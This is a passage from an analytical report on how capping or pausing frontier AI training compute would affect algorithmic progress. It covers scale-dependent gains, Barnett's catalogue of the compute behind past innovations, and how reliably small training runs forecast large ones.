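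They fitted an equation to these runs and used it to forecast a compute saving of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP, about thirty times their largest test budget. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Both used the same trillion tokens of text. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute. This confirms the size of the saving at one large budget, but one pair of models is not enough to measure how fast the saving grows.

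The saving appears to grow much more slowly with compute than it did in the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. For a model that activates 3.1 per cent of its experts, the fitted coefficients imply that each hundredfold rise in compute multiplies the saving by about 1.6, compared with 3.6 or 6 for the Transformer, depending on whose compute one counts. The 1.6 figure assumes that the equation's logarithm of compute is to base ten, the only reading that gives a result near 7×.

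*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) also found that the advantage over dense models widens as models and training budgets grow. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, quotes a 20× compute saving at 10²⁰ FLOP from that work. This is almost three times the Ant Group estimate, which was for 100 times as much compute, so the two studies agree that the advantage grows with compute but not on how large it is.

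An earlier study of 168 models, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022), found instead that the benefit of routing shrank as the underlying model grew. However, the researchers trained every model on 130 billion tokens, so the larger ones had less text per parameter. This probably explains much of the disagreement, since developers who enlarge a model normally give it more text. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers derived laws that cover model size and data together. Even so, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes cases in which extra experts mainly change the constant in a scaling law and leave the exponent alone, which would make the gain the same at every scale.

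If the saving is 7× instead of 2×, the revised MIT total rises from 3,360× to nearly 12,000×, and scale-dependent changes account for about 97 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. Some of that increase would have come after 2023, because the 7× figure reflects recent designs. But the higher total still suggests that the MIT paper's treatment of mixture-of-experts models understated the role of scale.

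### What remains when compute is fixed

Forethought used the first version of the MIT figures to estimate how fast methods would have improved without larger training runs. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months (about 3.3× per year). If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same inventions would have raised efficiency only 155-fold, doubling it about every 13 months (about 1.9× per year).

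The wait for a given rise in effective compute would then be considerably longer than the earlier calculations suggested. If training compute would otherwise have grown by 4.2× a year, freezing it while methods kept improving at 3.3× a year would make the wait 2.2 times as long. If the rate of improvement also fell to 1.9× a year, the wait would be 4.1 times as long. Forethought therefore expects a cap on the largest run to be more effective than previous estimates implied.

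The 13-month figure is uncertain, however. One passage in the first version of the MIT paper puts progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP at only 20× over about ten years, or a doubling every 28 months or so. Forethought also points out that nearly all of the 155× comes from the switch to Transformers. Without it, the remaining gains of 1.33× from smaller components and 2× from mixture-of-experts designs would amount to about 13 per cent a year.

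Other estimates of progress since the Transformer are somewhat higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* allows for improvements that the MIT group did not test. It offers a guess that changes to the core learning method have brought a gain of less than 10× since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Its author had no experience of training language models and presents the number as a rough impression. Patel and Han's runs imply 24 per cent a year for better recipes alone.

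Better training text makes these figures much higher. With data included, Patel and Han's rate is 1.9× a year, which happens to match the Forethought rate, though the sources of progress are almost entirely different. The forum post compares GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, with nanochat, a recent small model that matches its performance at about one six-hundredth of the cost. The post divides the saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning methods, 2.5× from more efficient use of the chips and 8× from data. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations, so required compute fell about fortyfold in seven years, or by 1.7× a year. This breakdown is a guess made to check whether the post's argument was plausible, and it adds little independent evidence.

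All these rates come from runs at least a million times smaller than today's largest. A pause in 2026 would cap training compute at a far higher level, where scale-dependent methods already work well. A new such method might show a gain of 1.1× at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 3× at 10²⁶, and a developer capped at 10²⁶ FLOP would get the 3× gain. The rate at 10¹⁸ FLOP may therefore understate progress during a frontier pause.

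*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) also covers AI systems that do AI research with an almost fixed supply of chips. As in a pause, new methods could not benefit from larger runs. Davidson agrees that past rates overstate progress under those conditions, but argues that the error is small if companies compare each year's methods with those of the year before, which is a more relevant comparison for frontier developers.

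In a hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then trains a better one in 2026 with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The scaling curve for the 2025 methods implies that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3× (10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵). To remove the effect of the larger run, it should test the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

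On those numbers, a freeze on compute would slow algorithmic progress by about a quarter. Effective compute had been growing tenfold a year. After the freeze, it would take 2.5 years to grow tenfold again, compared with 1.9 years if methods had continued to improve at 3.3× a year. The adjustment is much smaller than Forethought's because compute grew only threefold between the two models, whereas measuring against an LSTM includes all the growth in compute since 2017.

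Davidson's 2.5× lies between two estimates from the fitted curves. If every new method in the example had been as scale-dependent as the Transformer was relative to the LSTM, cutting the run to one third would have lowered the gain from 3.3× to about 2.2×. With the milder growth found for mixture-of-experts models, the gain would have fallen only to about 3.0×. Only the companies could replace the example's invented numbers with real ones, and Davidson asks them to publish the necessary data. Davidson also guesses that the high yearly rates rumoured to come from the leading laboratories are based on year-to-year comparisons of this kind.

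Running the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale assumes that the company would have found those methods during a freeze. Researchers may have noticed some of them only because the company was already testing larger models. In that case, progress under a freeze would fall below 2.5× in the first year, and perhaps further in later years as researchers ran out of ideas that earlier growth in compute had made discoverable.

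### Gains that stay hidden until training resumes

A low measured rate of algorithmic progress during a pause could also be a misleading guide to progress afterwards. If researchers can test a new method only in runs much smaller than the next frontier model, they will see only its gain at that smaller size. The table follows three imaginary methods, each of which reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²² FLOP. The first method's gain stays constant, while the gains of the other two grow, one at the rate fitted by Tian and colleagues and the other at the rate fitted by Gundlach and colleagues. Compute figures are for the run using the new method.

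| How the gain scales | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Like mixture-of-experts | 0.75× | 1.2× | 1.9× | 3.0× | 4.8× |
| Like LSTM to Transformer | 0.2× | 1.2× | 7.2× | 43× | 255× |

If a strict pause limited experiments to 10²² FLOP and developers then resumed with runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have measured the same small gain for all three methods, but the benefit in the first large run could be anywhere from 1.2× to 43×. The algorithmic overhang could therefore be much larger than the gains measured during the pause. Under a plain cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, developers could test each method at that size and use most of its benefit immediately. They would not see the further increase, for example from 3.0× to 4.8× at 10²⁸ FLOP, until they trained a larger model. The size of the unmeasured benefit depends on the gap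 in compute between the largest permitted test and the first run after the pause.

The bottom row is an extreme case. The field has adopted only one new architecture of that importance in the past decade, and the fitted slope comes from tiny models. Gains from several methods would also overlap, as the ablations showed, so multiplying these figures together would overstate the total.

Researchers might abandon some promising methods after early tests. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the method in the bottom row needs five times as much compute as the one it will eventually replace, and a researcher who tried it only at that size would probably drop it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, arguing that limits on compute make it harder both to discover scale-dependent improvements and to benefit from them.

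Testing a method at several scales reduces the problem. A researcher who ran the same method at 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP would see it go from five times worse to slightly better, and would have good reason to fit a curve and forecast the result at a larger scale. Tian and colleagues did this successfully for mixture-of-experts models. But testing at several scales uses more compute, and laboratories have many ideas to choose from, so they are least likely to run the extra tests when the first result is bad.

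Such methods would become easier to recognise when large runs resumed. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026. Even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100× instead of 1,000×, an advantage no one could miss. Similarly, a method worth 3× if researchers found it today might be worth 100× if they found it later and used it with far more compute. Progress could therefore be unusually fast for a while after a pause, even if researchers had found few improvements during the pause. Strictly speaking, undiscovered improvements are not part of the overhang, but they would have much the same effect on the first new models.

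There may also be less hidden progress, for two reasons. First, Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes a new set of methods worthwhile, which are then explored over several years as more researchers gain access to runs of that size. If so, recent compute growth would leave many such methods unexplored but testable under the cap when a pause began, and their gains would appear during the pause. Second, some gains shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering which found that removing poor text helps at small compute budgets, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A developer who had counted such savings during a pause would find the overhang smaller than expected in the first large run.

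## How much compute past discoveries needed

A cap on training runs can delay an improvement only if researchers need a forbidden run to find the improvement or to trust it. Past discoveries give some idea of how often they would. Researchers may need different amounts of compute to come up with an idea, to show in a first paper that it works, and to confirm it at the size at which developers will use it. Mixture-of-experts models went through all three stages. Researchers published the idea in 1991, using hardly any compute by modern standards. A team at Google built it into a large LSTM in 2017. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used about 10²³ FLOP on the experiments for a 2024 paper about its own version, which it later used in DeepSeek-V3.

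### Thirty-six innovations in two open models

Most of what we know about the compute needed for past discoveries comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their direct predecessors. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are leading models whose developers had described their training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained for ablations. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods need many chips at once but little total compute.

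The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. One H100 chip, which can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, could repeat them in about eleven hours at peak speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 2.5 million times as much compute as those experiments. FlashAttention, a 2022 method that speeds up a central step of the Transformer by working in chunks that fit into a chip's fastest memory, took 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The entry that used the most compute is multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead, with 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP in its first paper.

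Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Eight of these do the same calculation faster or in a better organised way. The result is mathematically identical, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check its quality. These innovations can still need a lot of hardware. One method for splitting a model across many chips required a cluster about as fast as 480 H100s.

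Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of them. Barnett concludes that compute caps are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures.

Those caps are far stricter than a frontier training pause. They limit all the compute a researcher uses over some period, while the simplest pause limits only the size of a single run. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run would not have stopped any experiment in the 36 papers, because even the most compute-intensive paper used about 1/260 of that across all its runs.

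### Recent innovations used much more

The finding that half would have survived combines cheap early work with expensive recent work. Sorting Barnett's entries by year gives the following counts.

| Compute allowed per paper | 2014–2021 (15 entries) | 2022–2023 (13) | 2024 (8) | All 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 12 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| 10²² FLOP | 14 | 9 | 1 | 24 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 15 | 11 | 3 | 29 |
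| 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 | 13 | 8 | 36 |

A limit of 10²¹ FLOP, a little less than training GPT-2 took, would have allowed most of the pre-2022 innovations but none of those from 2024. The hardware result has a similar weakness, because Barnett found chip speeds for only 23 of the innovations, none of them from 2024.

Among the papers that used a meaningful amount of compute, total compute grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Compute per dollar improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the rise. If both growth trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The median would reach 10²⁶ FLOP about five years later, and a cap at that level would then block a large share of the papers that first present an innovation.

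There are good reasons to doubt that discoveries will need that much. Researchers who have more chips tend to use them, so a paper's total compute may be well above what its discovery needed. Five of the eight entries from 2024 are DeepSeek's own work, and a company choosing components for its next flagship model has a strong reason to test them on large models. Experiments have also grown more slowly than the largest training runs. If frontier compute grows by 4.2× a year and the compute behind a typical innovation grows by 2.53×, the latter falls by about 40 per cent a year relative to the frontier.

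### Costs that the catalogue leaves out

Papers rarely report failed experiments. If each innovation actually took ten times the published compute, a budget of 10²² FLOP would have allowed 18 of the 36 innovations instead of 24. Unreported experiments matter a great deal for a limit on total research compute, but much less for a cap on single runs.

Barnett also counts only the paper that introduced each innovation, and confirmation at larger scale often came later or elsewhere. For example, the catalogue gives 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP for the experiments behind the Chinchilla scaling rule. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND approximation, that run took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five times the compute used to find the rule, so the catalogue's figure cannot include it.

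Confirming an idea does not always take so much compute. Two ideas appear twice in the catalogue because DeepSeek retested them, or tested its own version, after others had published them. One is fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to supply the missing text between two passages. The original experiments took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP and DeepSeek's took 8.6 × 10²². For the other, multi-token prediction, DeepSeek used 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the amount in the first paper. All of these amounts are far below 10²⁶ FLOP, but they come from models trained in 2024 or earlier. A developer preparing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP might want a final test at a tenth or a hundredth of that size, and a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would forbid the test at a tenth.

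Closed laboratories may use more compute, and the catalogue doesn't include their methods. In a podcast interview in February 2025, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that the company tests ideas in many small trials, followed by fewer large ones. Google rejects most ideas in the small trials, but it chooses what goes into the product in the final ones, where a cap is most likely to interfere.

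### A count that ignores importance

Barnett's analysis counts every innovation equally, regardless of how much compute it saved. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. The experiments behind Chinchilla scaling used about 2,600 times as much compute as those behind the Transformer. A compute budget the size of GPT-2's would have allowed the discovery of the Transformer, the most valuable innovation of the period, but prevented that of Chinchilla scaling, the second most valuable, at least through the experiments its discoverers ran.

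Thirteen of the 36 innovations on the list, like FlashAttention, mainly save time or memory by doing mathematically equivalent work more efficiently. They help a developer with a limited number of chips, but they hardly change the number of operations needed to train a given model. They would therefore do little to improve the best model permitted under a cap measured in FLOP. If they are excluded, a budget of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed only 7 of the remaining 23 innovations (30 per cent), and 10²⁴ FLOP would have allowed all 23.

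Only four entries concern preparing training text, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the measured gains. No entries cover post-training. Barnett suspects that post-training experiments have usually used less compute than pretraining experiments, but notes that this may change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. Barnett proposes measuring each innovation's compute-equivalent gain, so that researchers could compare it with the compute needed to develop the innovation.

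### Whether the largest gains need the largest runs

*LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo et al., 2025) divides innovations into two classes by how their benefit depends on compute. A compute-independent advance gives similar gains in small and large models. A compute-dependent advance greatly improves performance at high compute but helps little, or even hurts, at low compute. Compute-dependence is narrower than scale-dependence, because a method whose gain rises from 5× to 50× with scale is scale-dependent but useful at every size.

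The group, which includes Jack Sanderson and Henry Josephson, first estimated gains from published results, then ran its own trials with small versions of GPT-2 on a public collection of web text. It trained a baseline for 50,000 steps and calculated each method's gain from the number of steps a modified model needed to reach the same loss.

| Method | Class | Gain from published results | Model with about 50 million parameters | About 110 million |
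|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
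| The three independent methods together | Independent | – | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The three compute-independent methods together cut the required compute by about 3.5× in the smaller model. From this, Foley and colleagues conclude that models would keep improving even if the world's supply of compute stopped growing. They also conclude that hardware restrictions would slow progress, because the methods with the largest published gains are all compute-dependent.

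Josephson (2025) drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI's newsletter. Josephson wrote that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that perhaps 99 per cent of past gains came from compute-dependent methods. The article describes a test model with about 165 million parameters, while the revised paper reports the two sizes in the table. Multiplying the paper's published estimates within each class and comparing the products on a logarithmic scale gives a compute-dependent share of 86 to 89 per cent. This range includes the 88 per cent that Gundlach and colleagues found for scale-dependent changes by a different method, although both groups chose which innovations to include.

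The trials only weakly support the classification. They did not test either of the two methods with the largest gains, mixture-of-experts and the Transformer, because Foley and colleagues lacked the resources to test the first and every model they trained was already a Transformer. They also stopped training after about a twelfth of the steps that the full-size version of their model normally needs. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell from 3.48× to 1.80× when the model roughly doubled in size, which is hard to reconcile with a benefit that stays the same at every scale, although the short training may have caused the drop.

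The results for the compute-dependent methods are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention and multi-query attention both ended with a lower loss than the baseline. A lower loss should mean a gain above 1 under the paper's definition, but the paper reports gains of 0.96× and 0.93×.

### The benefit of multi-query attention

Josephson's main example of a benefit that small tests missed is multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer of Google introduced in 2019. When a Transformer generates text, it uses information from earlier tokens through several parallel components called attention heads. It normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each head and each earlier token. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of keys and values, so a layer with 32 heads needs only a thirty-second of the memory to store them.

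According to Josephson, researchers in 2019 did not immediately see the method's value because they tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious constraint. It became important when models grew and users wanted them to handle longer texts. Developers later adopted it in large models such as Google's PaLM.

The original test, on a small translation model, had measured a large benefit. Foley and colleagues report that multi-query attention cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, about a twelvefold speedup, with almost no change in translation quality and about the same training time. Few people in 2019, however, were trying to serve very large models to millions of users. The Chicago trials could not have detected the speedup because they measured only the loss during training.

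Multi-query attention is thus a poor guide to what a pause would hide. Its memory saving follows from simple arithmetic at any size, and it does not reduce the compute needed to train a model. Its drawback was harder to deal with. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that it performed somewhat worse than ordinary attention on texts of the same length, and that two later designs recovered most of the loss. Both are in Barnett's catalogue, and their experiments took far more compute than those for the original idea. The experiments for grouped-query attention, published in 2023, took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and those for DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention took 1.6 × 10²³ a year later.

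### The reply that the largest advances began in tiny runs

When Josephson posted the article on LessWrong, a critic replied that its central historical claim was false. The critic said researchers had first developed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention in runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude below the frontier. The critic guessed that the first successful trials used 5 to 100 times less compute than that, and that the larger runs in the papers helped verify the methods but may not have been essential.

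The Chicago paper's own estimate for the Transformer, which Foley and colleagues took from the translation results in the 2017 paper, supports this reply. The best earlier model for translating English into French had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The basic Transformer performed comparably with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about one twenty-third as much. A bigger Transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match a group of older models that had needed about fifty times as much. The Transformer was therefore already far ahead in runs that a single modern chip could finish within a day. Researchers could see its advantage without a frontier run, though the advantage probably grew afterwards.

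The critic argues more broadly that Josephson was answering the wrong question. It matters more whether careful small experiments can identify methods that will work in large models than whether those methods save as much compute in small ones. Tests at several sizes might identify even a method that does worse than the old one in small models. On this view, we can learn little about a pause from a list of scale-dependent improvements unless we also know how predictable each improvement was.

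The critic accepted that three famous inventions are limited evidence. Researchers are likely to find very large advances early and in small runs because these are the easiest to recognise, while a 1.2× improvement is much easier to miss. The versions of these inventions in today's models probably also depended on experiments that used more compute. The critic thought it quite plausible that the laboratories' current unpublished methods are harder to predict from small runs than the public inventions of 2017 and 2019.

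Discovering an idea is also different from deciding to rely on it. The Transformer's inventors only had to beat other translation systems of similar size, whereas a frontier developer has to be confident that a new component will work in a full-size run. The small experiments behind past discoveries are strong evidence that ideas would keep appearing during a pause, but much weaker evidence that developers could tell which ones to trust.

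### How large a small experiment has become

Josephson had already considered a related objection from Tom Davidson. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson asked whether progress depends on "near-frontier" experiments, such as those using 1 per cent of a laboratory's compute. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did.

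Josephson called this a fair point but answered that the meaning of "small" has changed. Leading laboratories now run experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s. These experiments are small next to a frontier run but enormous by the standards of a few years ago, and Josephson thinks they are large enough to reveal many compute-dependent effects. A hundred H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 10²³ FLOP in a month. That is as much as 2,600 times the compute used for the experiments in the Transformer paper, and about the same as for the typical 2024 entry in Barnett's catalogue.

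The fall in near-frontier experiments may also be too small to test Davidson's claim. If a laboratory has total compute C_t over some period and its frontier run takes C_f, the number of experiments it could run at 1 per cent of frontier size is

E = 100 × C_t / C_f

One participant in an online discussion of the argument guessed that E has fallen only a little at the leading laboratories over the past decade, because their total compute grew almost as fast as their largest runs. If so, we could not infer from steady progress what happens when near-frontier experiments become scarce.

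Josephson's answer supports limiting a laboratory's total compute more than it supports capping its largest run. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, an experiment of 10²³ FLOP would be a thousandth of the permitted size, and E would rise if the laboratory kept buying chips. Export controls that kept a company from obtaining hundreds of advanced chips could prevent these mid-sized experiments, but a cap on frontier runs alone would still allow them.

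Researchers might also look for different kinds of improvement once the largest runs stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme model in which better methods raise capability only up to a ceiling set by training compute, so progress eventually stops when compute is fixed. But it also suggests past methods may have favoured large scale because developers expected to keep scaling up. Barnett thinks strict caps could lead researchers to pursue innovations that take fewer resources to develop and are more useful in smaller systems. Progress would then be faster during a pause than past experience suggests, although methods chosen for the permitted size might be less useful when larger runs resumed.

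## How well small training runs predict large ones

A developer that finds a promising method in small experiments still has to decide whether to use it in a run that may be a thousand times larger. Small runs predict a large model's loss quite accurately as long as the training recipe stays the same. They are less reliable for choosing between recipes that perform almost equally well, as developers must do with many proposed improvements.

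### How a developer tests a change

To test a new optimiser for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a researcher trains a ladder of models of increasing size with the old optimiser, for example at 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, and a second ladder with the new one. Both ladders use the same text, and every model trains to the end of its schedule because unfinished runs can mislead. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss curves of different optimisers may cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

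The researcher also has to retune each model's hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text the model processes per step). The best values differ between methods. For weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, Wen and colleagues found a best value of about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, the usual choice for language models. Using the same value for both would put one of them at a disadvantage. Researchers also often tune the old method badly. By changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimiser could therefore appear to double training speed while being no better than a well-tuned AdamW.

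The researcher then takes the best run at each size and fits a scaling law to each ladder,

L(C) = E + aC^(−α)

where E is the irreducible loss. Extending both curves to 10²⁶ FLOP gives a forecast for the full run. If the new method looks better, the developer trains both versions at an intermediate size, such as 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, and checks whether the results lie on the curves. A method that passes joins a combined recipe, which needs its own test because separately measured gains overlap.

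The largest runs use most of the compute. Suppose the researcher tries 50 settings per method at 10²⁰ FLOP, 20 at 10²¹, 5 at 10²² and one at 10²³. The two ladders together take 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of 1 per cent of the planned run. A pair of confirming runs takes 2 per cent at 10²⁴ FLOP each and 20 per cent at 10²⁵. Developers can therefore run ladders for many ideas but large confirming runs for only a few.

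### How a small error reverses the verdict

Consider two methods in the largest test of such a ladder, at 10²³ FLOP. The old method has a reducible loss (the part above E) of 0.500, and the new one 0.495. The old method's exponent α is 0.050. The researcher's fit gives the new method an exponent of 0.051, but its true exponent is 0.048. At 10²⁶ FLOP the three curves give:

- old method: 0.500 × 1000^(−0.050) = 0.354
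- new method, forecast: 0.495 × 1000^(−0.051) = 0.348
- new method, actual: 0.495 × 1000^(−0.048) = 0.355

The developer expects an improvement and gets a slightly worse model. The table expresses the same result as a compute-equivalent gain.

| Size of run | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 1.22× | 1.22× |
| 10²⁴ | 1.28× | 1.12× |
| 10²⁵ | 1.34× | 1.02× |
| 10²⁶ | 1.40× | 0.93× |

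Here, a 6 per cent error in one exponent means that a method forecast to need nearly a third less compute actually needs 8 per cent more. The confirming run at 10²⁴ FLOP might not reveal the problem, because the forecast and actual losses there differ by only 0.003, and Wen and colleagues ignored improvements no larger than that when they tuned their optimisers. At 10²⁵ FLOP the difference is 0.005 and the method has almost no advantage left, so a careful developer would probably drop it.

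Small errors matter so much because loss falls very slowly with compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, give the relation

dC/C = −(1/α) × dL/L

With an exponent of 0.05, a 2 per cent change in loss corresponds to a 40 per cent change in the estimated compute.

### Forecasts that worked

The best-known successful forecast is the one OpenAI made for GPT-4 and described in 2023. Its researchers fitted a curve of the kind shown above to the losses of smaller models on a body of internal code. Each of those models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast, which the researchers made shortly after the GPT-4 run began, closely matched the final loss.

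All the models behind that forecast used the same recipe, so it did not show whether another recipe would have been better. Comparing recipes requires much more precision than forecasting the loss of one. A forecast that misses the reducible loss by 1 per cent looks excellent on a graph, but with an exponent of 0.05 that error is equivalent to a difference of about 20 per cent in compute. This is nearly the whole advantage of the new method in the example at 10²³ FLOP.

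Researchers can also use small models to choose a large model's settings. Training a frontier model dozens of times to find its best learning rate would be too expensive. In 2022, Yang and colleagues showed how to transfer hyperparameters between models of different width, meaning the number of values that each layer passes on. A wider layer adds up more inputs, so if the width doubles and every weight still moves by the same amount per step, the layer's output changes about twice as much, and training can become unstable. With Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, dividing the inner layers' learning rate by the factor by which the width has grown corrects for this. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, which then beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining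 the large model.

Later work extended the method to depth and to new optimisers. Qiu and colleagues transferred learning rates from 3-layer models to 192-layer models. They warn that the rule may need a correction when width grows more than tenfold, because a larger study found that the rule can set the learning rate considerably too high.

Alibaba's Qwen team fits curves to the best settings instead. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes how the team changed the architecture and the optimiser, refitted its curves, and checked the forecasts in larger runs. The new curve predicted a best batch size of 25.2 million tokens, twice the old value. The team tested this on a model with 0.89 billion active parameters and 4 trillion tokens of text, a run of about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The predicted batch size gave a loss of 1.5702, compared with 1.5774 for the old one and 1.5707 for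 a batch 50% larger than predicted. A moderate overestimate would therefore have raised the loss very little.

Large models also tolerate imperfect settings better than small ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried randomly chosen settings on models of several sizes. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent at 134 million. If the pattern continues, a pause would do little to prevent developers from finding good settings for a model larger than any they could train.

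### Whether a faster optimiser stays faster

Forecasting the benefit of a new method has proved harder, as research on optimisers shows. Wen and colleagues compared ten newer optimisers with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the amount of text the Chinchilla rule recommends. For the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time until no change helped, then fitted curves to predict good settings for the largest model. They measured speed-up by dividing the number of tokens AdamW needed to reach a given loss by the number the other optimiser needed.

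Earlier papers often claimed that new optimizers trained models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found a speed-up of at most 1.4×, which shrank as models grew. The best optimizers treat each matrix of weights as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. One of these, Muon, was about 1.4× as fast as AdamW in the smallest models but only about 1.1× as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved average benchmark scores. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. A developer that tested Muon only on the smallest models would have expected a substantial gain at larger sizes, where there might be none.

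Qiu and colleagues reached a different conclusion three months later. They tuned each optimiser thoroughly at 190 million parameters, then used transfer rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4× as fast as AdamW at every size. When they left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared. Even when they used a scaling rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speed-up fell to less than 1.1× at 1.4 billion parameters. The shrinking benefit might therefore come from poor settings in the larger models rather than from the optimiser itself.

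Wen's study doesn't rule out this explanation. At 1.2 billion parameters, the team ran a full search only for AdamW, to check its predicted settings, so Muon's settings may have been somewhat worse. But the speed-up had already fallen to about 1.3× in models of up to 520 million parameters, for which the team had tuned both optimisers. The two studies also used different amounts of text and different batch sizes. Neither covers much more than a ninefold range of model sizes, which is too narrow to distinguish a constant benefit from a slowly declining one.

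Developers have since used versions of Muon in much larger models. The Chinese company Moonshot used one to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and the Qwen team used Muon for most of the weights in a 125-billion-parameter model. Both evidently judged it worthwhile far beyond 7 billion parameters, although their choice is weaker evidence than a comparison with a matched AdamW run of the same size. If they were right, developers who believed the pessimistic extrapolation would have discarded a useful method.

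### How far a fitted curve reaches

Many researchers have concluded that models with fewer than about 100 million parameters are too small for reliable scaling laws. Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning rather than size. They fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 settings per model size, they could see no scaling law at all, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was visible but its forecasts were weak. They got an accurate law only with 256.

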